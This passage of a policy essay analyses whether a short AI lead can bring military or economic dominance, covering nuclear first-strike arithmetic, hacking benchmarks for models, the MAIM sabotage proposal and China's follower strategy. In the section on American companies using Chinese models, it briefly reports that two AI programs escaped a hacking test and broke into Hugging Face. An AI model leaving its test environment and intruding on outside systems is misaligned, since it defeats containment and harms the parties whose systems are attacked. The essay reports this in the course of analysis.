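| Shoot down the missiles fired in response | Predict their paths, tell warheads from decoys, design lighter interceptors | More missiles and decoys, hypersonic missiles, nuclear torpedoes, smuggled bombs |

Several of these responses need no advanced technology, so a country that is behind in AI can use them. Standing orders to retaliate already exist. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister for the commander to open if they judge that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. Missile defence looks especially hard. Winter-Levy cites a possible American system that would cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

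The attacker has to destroy almost every target at once, because a single surviving submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. Even a high success rate against each target is not enough. If the rival has 100 submarines, mobile launchers and silos, and the attacker has an independent 99% chance of destroying each one, it destroys all 100 only about 37% of the time (0.99^100). A 90% chance of destroying them all would require a success rate of about 99.9% against each. Real failures would not be independent, since a decoy that fools a sensor once will probably fool it again. That makes a perfect strike somewhat more likely than this calculation suggests, but it also means that more targets would survive a failed strike on average.

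*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) has a formula for how much an attacker would have to gain. A first strike succeeds with probability π and wins a prize worth V. If it fails, retaliation costs the attacker D. The attempt costs I either way. Striking is worthwhile only if

V > (I + (1 − π) × D) / π

If an attack loses the leader 10 units of value, and a failed one brings retaliation that destroys another 1,000, then an attack with a 50% chance of success is worthwhile on average only if winning is worth more than 1,020 units. The threshold falls to about 122 at a 90% chance and about 20 at 99%. A leader that is already richer and stronger than its rival may not expect to gain even that much from war.

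It also could not check whether the 99% was right. No one can rehearse a strike on every nuclear submarine in an ocean, and malware tested on a rival's real command network could look like the start of an attack. Lalwani asks listeners to imagine telling a president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would have to trust the system enough to launch hundreds or thousands of warheads.

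Nuclear strategists disagree about whether an attacker must destroy nearly all of an enemy's weapons to gain an advantage. According to Winter-Levy, most academics think destroying 90% of Russian or Chinese weapons would achieve little, because the remaining 10% would still devastate the United States. American policy has long favoured "damage limitation", the idea that losing two cities is very different from losing 20, and that an enemy who knows this will take American threats more seriously. On this view, an AI lead could give a country leverage well before it made a disarming strike safe.

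### Could AI move faster than the defender?

Winter-Levy and Lalwani assume that defenders have time to respond. They accept that this assumption might fail if AI went from below human ability to far above it within weeks or months. If AI then produced new military capabilities faster than the threatened state could adapt, one side's weapons would at times be unusually vulnerable. Something milder happened between the 1960s and the 1980s, when the US Navy became good at tracking noisy Soviet submarines, though never good enough for a disarming strike.

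*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that past weapons developed slowly enough for rivals to protect their forces, whereas AI that automated military research could put one state years or decades ahead. In its example, if the United States had had a fully developed ICBM in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers, both countries would have been tempted to strike first.

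*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes the most detailed technical case that an AI lead could bring military dominance. Govind Pimpale, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that deterrence has lasted more because defeating it is expensive than because it is physically impossible. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, building missiles is cheaper than stopping them. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while a rival without such AI still paid $1 million per missile, stopping missiles would become cheaper. The leader could then afford tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, radar satellites to detect submarines' wakes, and underwater drones to follow the submarines. More accurate missiles could also use smaller warheads. Pimpale thinks this might reduce the deaths from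 a disarming strike from millions to tens of thousands, and so weaken the moral barrier to launching one.

Pimpale expects AI to make military hardware about ten times cheaper, but the interceptor in his example becomes a hundred times cheaper. A tenfold cut would only bring its cost down to the missile's. He bases his estimate partly on the accounts of two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, where research and administration make up between 49% and 69% of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall by a factor of two to three. The remaining savings would have to come from production, which mixes office work with welding, assembly and parts. Pimpale notes that many parts are expensive mainly because of the engineering behind them, so costs might fall further, but a hundredfold cut looks far off.

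Pimpale expects these changes by the mid-2030s, and the defender would see the satellites going up. His scenario therefore needs a large lead that lasts for years. Edward Geist, a RAND researcher whom Fearon cites, argues that combining the sensor data for a perfect strike may be impossible for any computer. Winter-Levy would not go that far, but expects that even if the technology arrived overnight, governments would need time to test it and develop new doctrine.

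### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years. It tested its first in July 1945 and dropped two on Japan the following month. The Soviet Union tested its first on 29 August 1949.

American experts had disagreed about how long the monopoly would last. In 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw the government's wartime research, warned that another capable country could catch up in three or four years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union might need as long as 20. In July 1948 the CIA told President Truman that the first Soviet bomb would most probably come in mid-1953 and could not come before mid-1950. The Soviet Union beat that earliest date by most of a year. It had help from spies such as Klaus Fuchs, a Manhattan Project physicist who passed on the design of the plutonium bomb,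 which the first Soviet bomb closely copied. But the Soviet Union still had to find uranium and build reactors, which took much of the four years.

America's monopoly on the atomic bomb did not compel the Soviet Union to do much. Soviet leaders rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy in 1946. They tightened their hold on Eastern Europe, supported a communist takeover in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and blockaded West Berlin that June. Truman responded partly by sending B-29s to Britain. This was the type of bomber that had attacked Hiroshima, but the aircraft he sent could not carry atomic bombs. Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949, after Western aircraft had kept the city supplied for almost a year. The bomb may have made him more cautious. Soviet forces did not shoot down the supply planes, and they had left northern Iran in 1946 under diplomatic pressure.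 Historians cannot easily separate the bomb's influence from that of American wealth and the Western alliance.

Some people proposed attacking the Soviet Union while only the United States had nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that even the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, suggested preventive nuclear strikes. Winter-Levy says American leaders thought the public would not tolerate such an attack, and did not want another war or the reputation of having started one.

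There were also military reasons to doubt that a preventive war would work. The United States had only nine atomic bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 in mid-1948, and crews had to assemble each one by hand. In May 1949 a committee of officers under General Hubert Harmon concluded that even a successful atomic attack on Soviet cities would not by itself force a surrender, while the Soviet army could have marched into Western Europe. In April 1950, a few months after the American atomic monopoly ended, the policy paper NSC-68 rejected preventive war as unlikely to succeed and morally repugnant to many Americans.

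The history is strong evidence that even a monopoly on a terrible weapon does not automatically bring dominance, and the American monopoly lasted far longer than the present lead in AI. It is weaker evidence about what a different government would do, since a leader with fewer scruples or more than 50 bombs might have behaved differently. The United States was also held back partly by having so few bombs, whereas a government with enough chips could run thousands of copies of a new model within days.

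### What Claude Mythos Preview was worth

Hacking is probably the quickest way to turn a better model into a weapon, so Claude Mythos Preview is a useful test of what a short lead can do. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 and, through a programme called Project Glasswing, gave it to selected organisations so they could find and fix flaws in their software.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 hacking tests into one score. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of three to 13 months. That is its lead over the trend, not over its closest rival. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released 16 days later, was two to three months ahead of the trend. On Epoch's measure, Anthropic therefore led OpenAI by the equivalent of roughly four months of progress.

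On UK AISI's simulated 32-step attack, at least, Anthropic's lead over its nearest competitor lasted about three months. Early reports made the lead look smaller. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in two, but AISI had tested an early version of Mythos Preview. A newer version completed the attack six times, against three for GPT-5.5, and became the first model to complete a second, harder simulation. OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, came out in early July and did better on the 32-step attack than Mythos 5, the slightly stronger successor to Mythos Preview, according to The Decoder.

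Chinese developers took longer. Mint's *Chinese startup claims it can match Mythos level performance* reports that 360 Security Technology said in June that its flaw-finding tool matched Mythos. The company's chief executive, Zhou Hongyi, said such a weapon "can't remain solely in American hands". The strongest Chinese open-weight model that month, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, was about level with Claude models released between November 2025 and February 2026, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, so it had not matched the jump Mythos Preview made. In July, Kimi K3 still could not turn any of the test flaws into a full attack.

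In August Z.ai came closer with GLM-5.3. The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* reports the company's figures:

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (confirming that flaws are real) | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench (turning flaws into attacks) | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| Attack-writing tasks completed in two hours | 105 | 181 |
| Attack-writing tasks completed in six hours | 130 | 247 |

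The tie on CyberGym means little because the best models already score close to the maximum there, according to Epoch. On the harder tests, GLM-5.3 was still well behind four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

The organisations in Project Glasswing made good use of the interval. Epoch found that 21 notable organisations recorded 142% more serious flaws than the 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May. Mozilla found 271 flaws in an early version of Firefox, and Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. But the gain may be due as much to money as to the model. Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use, and the same spending on older models might have found many of the same flaws. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had already scanned their code with other AI tools, and Mythos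 Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

A government that had kept such a model secret could have spent several months collecting flaws that would let it into its rivals' networks. Some would have outlasted the lead, since a flaw stays useful until somebody repairs it. But most would have been in ordinary commercial software, and nuclear command networks are far better protected than the undefended simulations that Mythos Preview broke into. Project Glasswing probably also reduced what an American attacker could do with the lead, because the repairs to Firefox and curl protect users in China too.

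### Attacking a lead before it matures

A lead could cause a war even if it didn't bring dominance, because a government that believes its rival will soon be unbeatable has a reason to act while it still can. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) describes how foreign governments watching American companies build powerful AI might fear that the United States will use it to destroy their independence, and might accept a risk of nuclear war to prevent that. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a narrower case, in which a leading military power expects its rivals to develop effective missile defences and feels pressure to strike first, before it loses its advantage.

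*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* uses its formula to argue that rivals racing to AGI have no restraint like the threat of retaliation between nuclear powers. A state can survive a nuclear standoff by waiting, but in the paper's model a state that waits in the AGI race loses everything to the winner and still faces any catastrophe the winner causes. The argument assumes that whoever gets AGI first will dominate completely. If Fearon is right that a nuclear-armed loser could still threaten the winner's cities, a state that waits would lose much less than the model implies.

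Governments have considered preventive attacks before. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States thought seriously about crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but held back, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points to the Cuban missile crisis, when the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war to keep a rival from gaining an advantage. It describes attacks on data centres as most plausible if a rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion. Winter-Levy gives a reason to doubt that leaders would attack, which is that they know what nuclear war looks like but cannot be sure that living with a rival that has won the race to AGI would be so terrible.

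Hendrycks and colleagues want to turn this danger into a source of stability. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. No state would make an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence, because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, with methods ranging from covert cyberattacks that ruin training runs to missile strikes on data centres. They believe the AI powers are already in this position, and want governments to support it by agreeing on steps of escalation, placing data centres far from cities, and letting rivals see what happens inside them. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* makes the same proposal and adds that the United States must make its threat of retaliation clear.

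MAIM is harder to operate than the nuclear deterrence it is modelled on. A government can tell when a rival has launched hundreds of missiles, but it has no comparable signal that an AI project has become a bid for dominance. It would have to act on the kind of intelligence that produced the false belief in a missile gap. Pimpale argues that sabotage works only if it comes early, because a rival that has trained a very capable model already has what it needs. A state that feels threatened therefore has to act before the evidence is clear. A missile strike on a data centre would probably start a war. A quieter attack, such as corrupting a training run, is less likely to start one but may delay the project by only a few weeks.

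In another chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, the RAND researcher Karl Mueller considers how a state could protect itself from such an attack. It could hide and harden its projects, threaten to retaliate, or give rivals a reason to wait, such as openness or a share of the technology. Hiding the projects makes it harder for rivals to judge their progress, which adds to the uncertainty that MAIM's designers want to reduce. A state can't easily threaten to retaliate for covert sabotage, because it may never learn who did it. Sharing the technology could work, but the state would give up part of the lead it was trying to protect.

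## How does a follower's strategy differ from a leader's?

If a lead of a few months rarely brings dominance, a government might do better to follow close behind its rival. A government using this second-mover strategy lets others pay for discovery, then copies the result, makes it cheaper and spreads it. Companies have long faced the same choice with new products, and economists have studied how it turns out for them.

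### What it costs to be first

*First-Mover Advantages*, a 1988 paper by Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery in the *Strategic Management Journal*, reviews research on three ways a company can gain from being first. The company learns from experience and may be able to protect what it learns with patents or secrecy. It can take scarce assets, such as the best sites or suppliers, before competitors want them. It can also win customers who later find switching expensive. But later entrants can copy the pioneer's work for less than the pioneer spent, and they can wait to see what sells. A change in technology may give them another opening, especially if the pioneer is reluctant to replace a product that still makes money.

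Copying is cheaper than inventing, though not always by much. In a 1981 study of 48 new products, Edwin Mansfield and two colleagues found that imitators spent on average about 65% of what the innovator had spent and took about 70% as long. Being first is also risky. In 1993, Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis traced the history of 50 product categories and found that nearly half of the pioneers had failed.

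In AI, the leader's clearest advantage is in scarce assets. American companies have about seven times China's compute, and they can outbid Chinese laboratories for researchers. Qian reports that Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $650 billion in 2026, an average of about $160 billion each, according to Kyle Chan's testimony to Congress, which Brookings published. Alibaba plans to invest just over $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year.

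The leader probably learns more from experience too. Developers now get many of their gains from post-training, the stage that refines particular skills. Qian cites an estimate that post-training accounted for about 5% of the compute used by OpenAI and Anthropic in early 2024, with a projected share of 55% in late 2026. Post-training needs specialised examples of difficult work, and a company with many professional customers can more easily find out where its models fail. China's industry for producing these examples is still young.

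Customers are easier to lose. ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million monthly users and ChatGPT has more than twice that many weekly users, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. But a software developer can often switch models by editing a few lines of code.

The follower saves mostly by not having to find out what works. After OpenAI released o1, DeepSeek knew that reasoning models were possible. The follower can also undercut the leader, which may be reluctant to respond, as Lieberman and Montgomery argue about pioneers. OpenAI and Anthropic earn their money by selling access to closed models, so they would lose revenue if they published the weights. A Chinese company with few foreign customers has much less to lose. The drawback of this strategy is that it leaves the follower less money to spend on its next model. By 80,000 Hours' figures, China's six leading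 AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

### Cheap models abroad, AI in industry at home

CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* describes China's approach as investment in core industries, reliable open-source platforms and the use of AI throughout the economy. The idea is that models built for specific commercial tasks will pay off sooner than frontier models, and that low prices will win customers in developing countries.

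Chinese open-weight models have spread. *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* (Munga, 2026) reports that developers have published more than 150,000 adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, compared with 83,000 of Google's, the second most. These counts show how much developers experiment with a model, not how much work businesses do with it.

Jane Munga, who works on Africa at the Carnegie Endowment, also warns against mistaking these choices for loyalty to China. Open-weight models are easy to adopt but also easy to leave. For example, the Ugandan developer of Sunflower, a language model for several languages, built it on Qwen 3 but used Google's open-weight Gemma for newer work. Gemma cost about the same to train, needed less compute to run and fitted on phones. It could also learn speech, which matters where many people cannot read.

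American companies use Chinese models too. Airbnb relies on Qwen for customer service, according to CSIS. *China has subverted the AI race* (Cain, 2026) reports that two OpenAI programs escaped from a hacking test in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face. When Hugging Face's security team tried to investigate with the best American models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests, so the team used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own machines instead.

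Some Chinese scholars want the state to pursue foreign markets much more aggressively. In *China's AI Strategy*, Di Dongsheng, a Renmin University professor who often talks with officials, recommends a "land-grabbing" mentality towards intermediate countries, winning their markets at the lowest possible cost and even at a loss. His proposal isn't government policy.

China's domestic plan is the AI+ Initiative of August 2025, in which the State Council wants the use of AI agents and AI-equipped devices to exceed 70% in priority fields by 2027 and 90% by 2030. China starts with a highly automated industrial base. CSIS counts about 2.03 million robots working in Chinese factories in 2024, compared with 394,000 in American ones. *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (Klaassen and McDonald, 2026) reports that China has 18 fully automated port terminals, with 27 more under construction.

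### Choice or necessity?

Chinese leaders wanted AI used throughout the economy well before Washington restricted chip exports in 2022. Their 2017 plan aimed for a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan by 2030 and related industries worth more than 10 trillion, so even then they expected most of the value to come from applications. American Affairs, a policy journal, attributes the contrast with Washington to a real difference in how the two governments think about developing and spreading AI. Dan Wang reports in The Freedom Frequency that some Chinese researchers also believe combining AI with robots is a better route to general intelligence than improving models alone, which makes robotics a way for them to compete for the frontier.

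The laboratories look much less content to follow. Chan told Congress that DeepSeek and Alibaba also talk about achieving AGI. In September 2026 Alibaba announced plans for models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, two to four times the size of Kimi K3 (The Straits Times, *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, 2026). When Chinese laboratories could rent Nvidia's best chips abroad, they used them to train bigger models. All this suggests they trail the Americans mainly because they lack compute.

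An essay reposted by Kritik Bakış describes two extreme readings of Beijing's intentions. In one, Beijing is racing hard for the frontier. In the other, it cares mostly about adoption and backs an occasional large model to signal progress and keep Washington fixated on the frontier. The second reading would require officials to have remarkable control over fiercely competing companies. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* more plausibly attributes the Chinese approach to both industry constraints and government priorities.

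Publishing weights seems to be partly a choice and partly a necessity. It helps a company that is behind get noticed, so companies will probably publish less as they catch up. Anthropic's report that Chinese companies now keep their best models to themselves fits this. So does a draft rule that China's Commerce Ministry published on 16 October 2026, which would add 23 AI technologies to the country's export-control list. According to The Straits Times, it would restrict the core technology of models trained on sensitive data if they have at least 2 trillion parameters or rank among the world's ten best.

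China's draft export rules don't cover open-source technology that is already public, and they promise automatic licences for some other open-source exports. But exporters of anything on the list must already register, which ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) calls unprecedented for a draft. Officials would have little reason to guard China's models if they expected the country always to be a follower.

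Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, interviewed in 凤凰网's *与美国AI竞争，中国遇到哪些困难？* (2026), expects that further American restrictions on Chinese models would shift China from chasing closed American models to competing over the world's open-source ecosystem. She thinks Washington fears that contest most.

### Jeffrey Ding's marathon

A follower could gain much more than market share if Jeffrey Ding is right about how great powers rise. Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, studies general-purpose technologies such as electricity, the few inventions that keep improving for decades and are used in almost every industry. Many theories attribute a great power's rise to dominating the newest industries and collecting the profits. Xi Jinping seemed to share this view in 2018, when he spoke of the power of "disruptive technological innovation" to change history.

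Ding (2024) argues in *The Innovation Fallacy* that adopting a technology matters more than inventing it. He says the large gains come when thousands of ordinary companies learn to use the technology, which may take decades. That depends more on having many competent engineers and close links between universities and industry than on a few brilliant inventors. His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* tests the theory on three industrial revolutions.

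| Period | Leader in the newest industries | Country that gained most | What it adopted more widely |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the late 18th century | Britain, in cotton textiles | Britain | Iron machinery, with many skilled mechanics to build and adapt it |
| From about 1870 | Germany, in chemicals | United States | Machine tools and interchangeable parts, with many mechanical engineers |
| From the 1960s | Japan, in memory chips and consumer electronics | United States | Computers, with many software engineers |

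The American cases provide most of the support for Ding's argument. Britain led in both invention and adoption, so there he has to rely on timing, arguing that the large gains came only after machinery had spread far beyond cotton. A summary of his book by the bank UBS describes Britain's lead giving way to American and German dominance, but Germany matters to Ding mainly because the United States pulled further ahead even though Germany excelled in chemistry.

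Three cases are a small sample, and each has other explanations. The collapse of property and share prices, for instance, caused much of Japan's stagnation after 1990. AI may also spread faster than earlier technologies. According to South China Morning Post's *China vs. USA* (2026), Ding expects a "diffusion marathon" lasting decades because companies need skilled people to adapt a new technology to their work. But AI can supply some of that skill itself. If an AI agent can connect a factory's machines to a model, a country may not need a generation of engineers to do it, and the country with the best agents may also adopt AI fastest.

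Ding's theory favours whichever country adopts a technology most widely, and that can be the leader as well as a follower. He called China "very much a fast follower" in EIG's *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy* (2024), and he told The Wire China that the United States is better at spreading key technologies. Yet people often cite him to argue that China is winning, as Klaassen and McDonald do when they suggest that China may be years ahead in using AI.

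### Which country is better placed to adopt AI?

In November 2026, *Foreign Affairs* published the most detailed case for an American advantage in AI adoption, in an essay that the Azerbaijani news site Minval carries in Russian. It opens by citing former Australian prime minister Kevin Rudd, who said in October that China was many steps ahead in putting AI to use. According to the essay, this impression comes largely from announcements. After DeepSeek's success in early 2025, Chinese hospitals, state companies and local governments rushed to install its models. Within months, analysts found that many had bought standalone machines without connecting them to the software they used.

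The essay traces the problem to Chinese organisations' limited use of cloud computing, business software and electronic records. On average, American companies use cloud computing more than twice as much as Chinese ones, and the American market for business software is about ten times as large. Small Chinese hospitals that tried DeepSeek found they had no systems to collect the data it needed, and many rural ones still kept records on paper. In the United States, 95% of doctors use electronic records.

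Links between universities and industry, which matter so much in Ding's theory, also favour the United States. Between 2015 and 2019, American researchers published more than twice as many AI papers written jointly by academics and companies as Chinese researchers did. China awarded more doctorates in science and engineering in 2022, about 50,000 against 34,000 in the United States, but only 38 Chinese universities had a researcher who published at a leading AI conference in 2023 and 2024, compared with 150 American ones. The essay also presents the AI+ Initiative as a handicap, because local officials may spend money on vague national priorities instead of proven uses.

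This is good evidence about which country finds it easier to adopt AI, but weaker evidence about which has adopted more, because some of the figures predate ChatGPT and the surveys of actual use contradict one another. Klaassen and McDonald make the opposite case by pointing out that DeepSeek had reached 260 hospitals across nearly every province, but that is less than 1% of China's more than 35,000 hospitals.

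The United States probably has the advantage in offices, where workers already use cloud software that can quickly add a new model. China has the advantage in factories and ports, where its companies have long used automation. Offices may matter more at first, because today's models are used mostly for text and code. If AI moves into machines, Chinese manufacturers could gain a great deal without China ever having the best model.

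### Who still needs the best model?

A follower's cheap model threatens the leader only if customers will settle for it. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, thinks more and more of them will. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Who’ll Win AI Race?*, he compares improvements in frontier models to raising a car's top speed from 300 to 500 miles an hour, which matters to racing drivers but not to most people. An essay in Foreign Affairs supports his view with a Stanford study, which found that local models, which run on a person's own computer, could accurately answer 23% of queries in 2023 and 71% in 2025.

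Demand for the best models may not shrink in this way. People ask for harder things as models improve, and existing queries don't include the requests that nobody makes yet because no model can handle them. The revenue gap between American and Chinese companies also suggests that many customers still pay for quality, although open-weight companies earn little from much of the use their models get.

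Furman makes exceptions for cybersecurity and cutting-edge research, which are also the uses that governments worry about most. An attacker gains from finding a flaw that the defender's weaker model missed. A laboratory that uses AI to build better AI wants the best model it can get, and an army may want the best targeting software. Furman's argument is therefore much stronger for the commercial race than for the military one.

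Even in these fields, the leader has to hurry. RAND's *How AI Innovation Becomes Geopolitical Power* (2026) expects breakthroughs in hacking, and later perhaps in biology and codebreaking, to reach rivals quickly because most will come from private companies and academics. It recommends that the US government build a "conversion machine" to turn each discovery into defences and weapons before rivals have it too.

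### The battleship that made other battleships obsolete

A leader can also give followers an opening by changing the technology on which everyone competes. The usual example is HMS Dreadnought, which Britain completed in December 1906. She carried ten 12-inch guns, where most earlier battleships had four heavy guns and a mixture of smaller ones, and her steam turbines made her faster. She outclassed every other battleship, including those in Britain's own fleet, which was the world's largest. Germany had little hope of matching that older fleet, but it could now concentrate on the new type, in which Britain led by only one ship.

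Historians are now less inclined to see Britain's decision to build Dreadnought as a blunder, because other navies were already moving towards the same design. The US Congress authorised two battleships with only big guns in March 1905, seven months before Britain began building Dreadnought, and Japan had started a ship first planned on similar lines. If Britain had waited, another navy would probably have made its fleet obsolete instead.

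Historians disagree about whether Britain built HMS Dreadnought mainly to counter Germany. Jon Sumida and Nicholas Lambert stress that Admiral Fisher, who pushed the project through, wanted to save money, preferred fast battlecruisers and had France and Russia in mind as well. Matthew Seligmann argues that the navy was already worried about Germany in the first years of the twentieth century.

Britain also stayed ahead. Dreadnought reduced the value of Britain's old ships, but Britain still had the shipyards that had finished Dreadnought in about 14 months. Germany began its first comparable ship in July 1907 and needed more than two years to finish it. Germany also had to widen the Kiel Canal to fit the new ships, and by about 1912 it was giving priority to its army. In August 1914 Britain had about 20 dreadnought battleships and Germany had 13.

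The nearest equivalent in AI is o1, which helped DeepSeek by making scale matter less, but American companies kept their chips. A reset helps a follower most when it also makes the leader's capacity to build less valuable, and no change in AI has yet made compute less valuable.

### When following fails

A follower depends on seeing and using what the leader makes, and the leader can take that away. The Washington Examiner's *America's AI edge is trust. China is betting we'll squander it* (2026) reports that on 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company had to disable both models worldwide. Access returned on 1 July. Days after the order, Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which anyone could download, and Z.ai's shares rose by as much as 48%. The short closure seems to have helped the follower by giving foreign customers a reason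 to look elsewhere.

A long closure could hurt a follower more. If American laboratories kept their best models only for internal use, Chinese developers could neither distil them nor learn from their release which methods worked. But the laboratories would lose revenue, so they have a strong reason not to do this unless a government makes them or the models become more valuable inside the company than on the market.

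Following also fails if the leader's advantage compounds, because the follower then copies a model that its rival has already used to build something much better. It fails, too, if being late once does permanent damage. A company that enters a market six months late can cut its prices and win customers back, but a government whose networks an enemy has already disabled can't recover by obtaining the same model six months later. The sensible policy for a follower is therefore to accept a lag in commercial products and fund its own defences in the few fields where a lag could do permanent damage. China's draft controls, which also cover AI agents for defence and critical infrastructure, suggest that its officials already treat these fields differently.

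### Countries that can do neither

Most countries cannot build a frontier model or follow a few months behind. Furman says Europe has an "OK" model but is "not in the running", and that nobody else has one. Winter-Levy and Leicht (2026), in *The AI Divide*, warn that the rivalry between the United States and China could leave most countries behind. In an essay available in Chinese as 虎嗅网's *谷歌前CEO与斯坦福学者联合撰文：AI是“帝国技术”，中美将重演帝国兴衰？* (2026), the historian Niall Ferguson, Lisa Klaassen and Eric Schmidt describe two "AI empires" that can make every other country wanting advanced AI depend on them, even without alliances or coercion.

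China is courting these countries. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which now has 37 member states. The draft export controls promise members help building up their AI, according to عرب 48's *تقرير* (2026), which summarises an article by Daniel Remler. Remler, a former State Department official, sees the organisation as part of China's competition with the United States and wants Washington to make a better offer. Smaller states could benefit if the two powers compete for them.

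But China's offer is not secure either. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, explains that China's draft export controls, though not final, could create uncertainty for Indian companies that build on Chinese open-weight models. Anyone who has downloaded a model can keep running it whatever Beijing decides, but may not get the next one.

*The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026), from the University of Cambridge's Bennett School, argues that the race metaphor harms follower countries because it makes their choice look like picking a side. It recommends that each government find out exactly where it depends on foreign suppliers, support open-source models, and use public purchasing and competition law to keep alternatives available. Vietnam combines a national technology company, FPT, with research on models for local languages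 and partnerships abroad. India has built digital public services that it now sells to other countries.

Britain shows how easily a follower's strategy can contradict itself. It has strong research, and industries such as finance that could use AI well. Its industrial strategy promises to help British AI companies grow, but the government signals that it will go easier on the dominant technology firms they compete with. The government also pays for compute and research without getting public bodies to commit to using the results.

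A few countries can aim for a more powerful position by making themselves indispensable to the supply chain. The Netherlands has ASML and Taiwan has TSMC, and neither country needs a frontier model to matter to both rivals. Few others could build such a position quickly, since those companies took decades to build theirs. For most governments, the realistic aim is to use AI well and be able to change suppliers. The Ugandan developers who moved from Qwen to Gemma could do so because both models were open and the developers had the skills to retrain either one.

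## What does win-or-lose thinking do to decisions, and what could replace it?

The Ugandan developers of Sunflower switched from Alibaba's model to Google's because they wanted one that ran well on phones. An official who thinks of AI as a race would be tempted to count the switch as an American win. This habit does little harm in a case like this, but it can do great harm when one government judges another's strength and intentions.

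### Mistakes in judging a rival

The easiest mistake is to combine many contests into one ranking. Ryan Fedasiuk did this when he concluded from Kimi K3's very uneven results that China had caught up in frontier AI. Anyone who draws a single verdict from such results has to decide how much each one counts. A country that leads by 10 points in models and trails by 15 in adoption comes out ahead only if models count for more than 60% of the total, and no test can show whether they should.

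People who see a race also tend to assume their rival wants the same prize. In a March 2025 submission that Abiri quotes, OpenAI warned the White House of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". The 2030 date matches China's 2017 plan, but that plan does not clearly call for first place. The warning fits the ambitions of some Chinese companies, but as a description of the Chinese state it was a guess, and a convenient one for a company asking for lighter rules. An analyst who looks only for an attempt to overtake could miss China succeeding at its plainer aim of spreading AI through the economy.

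A third error is to treat a temporary lead as settled. On 26 September 2026, Trump told reporters that the United States was ahead of China by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half" and would stay ahead, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Most public estimates that year put the lead at four to nine months. Trump may have been counting unreleased models, which could explain his higher figure. But even if he was right about the lead that day, a country a year behind this autumn could be six months behind next autumn. Declaring a lead over too soon is just as common an error. Axios said in July that China had "erased" the American lead, which still existed in November.

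The last mistake is to read every gain for the rival as a loss for oneself. David Sacks did this when he took Kimi K3's first place on a coding leaderboard as a sign that the United States might lose. Chinese state media reasoned similarly the same month. Asia Times (2026) reports that they attributed the American request for AI talks to fear that Beijing was gaining the upper hand, after China had formed AI partnerships with 28 countries. The simpler explanation is that both governments have reasons to worry about hackers and runaway AI agents, whether or not either is losing. Some rival gains do hurt, and a Chinese model that could write working attacks on Chrome would be bad for American companies. But Hugging Face's security team also turned to a good Chinese model for help after the break-in that July.

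### Treating rules as a handicap

These errors affect policy most directly through the argument that safety rules would make a country lose the race. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "excessive regulation" could kill the AI industry as it was taking off. That May, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, and supporters warned that the United States would lose to China without it. The ban did not become law.

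Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, calls dropping rules to gain a lead in AI the "Regulation Sacrifice". He argues that it makes sense only if the lead will last, rules slow innovation substantially, and the extra speed makes the country safer on balance.

His evidence against a durable lead is how quickly China catches up. That is a good reply to anyone who expects a final victory, but a weaker one to someone who only wants to stay six months ahead. Even that smaller goal involves a difficult tradeoff, because the country would have to go without the rules for as long as it wanted to keep the lead.

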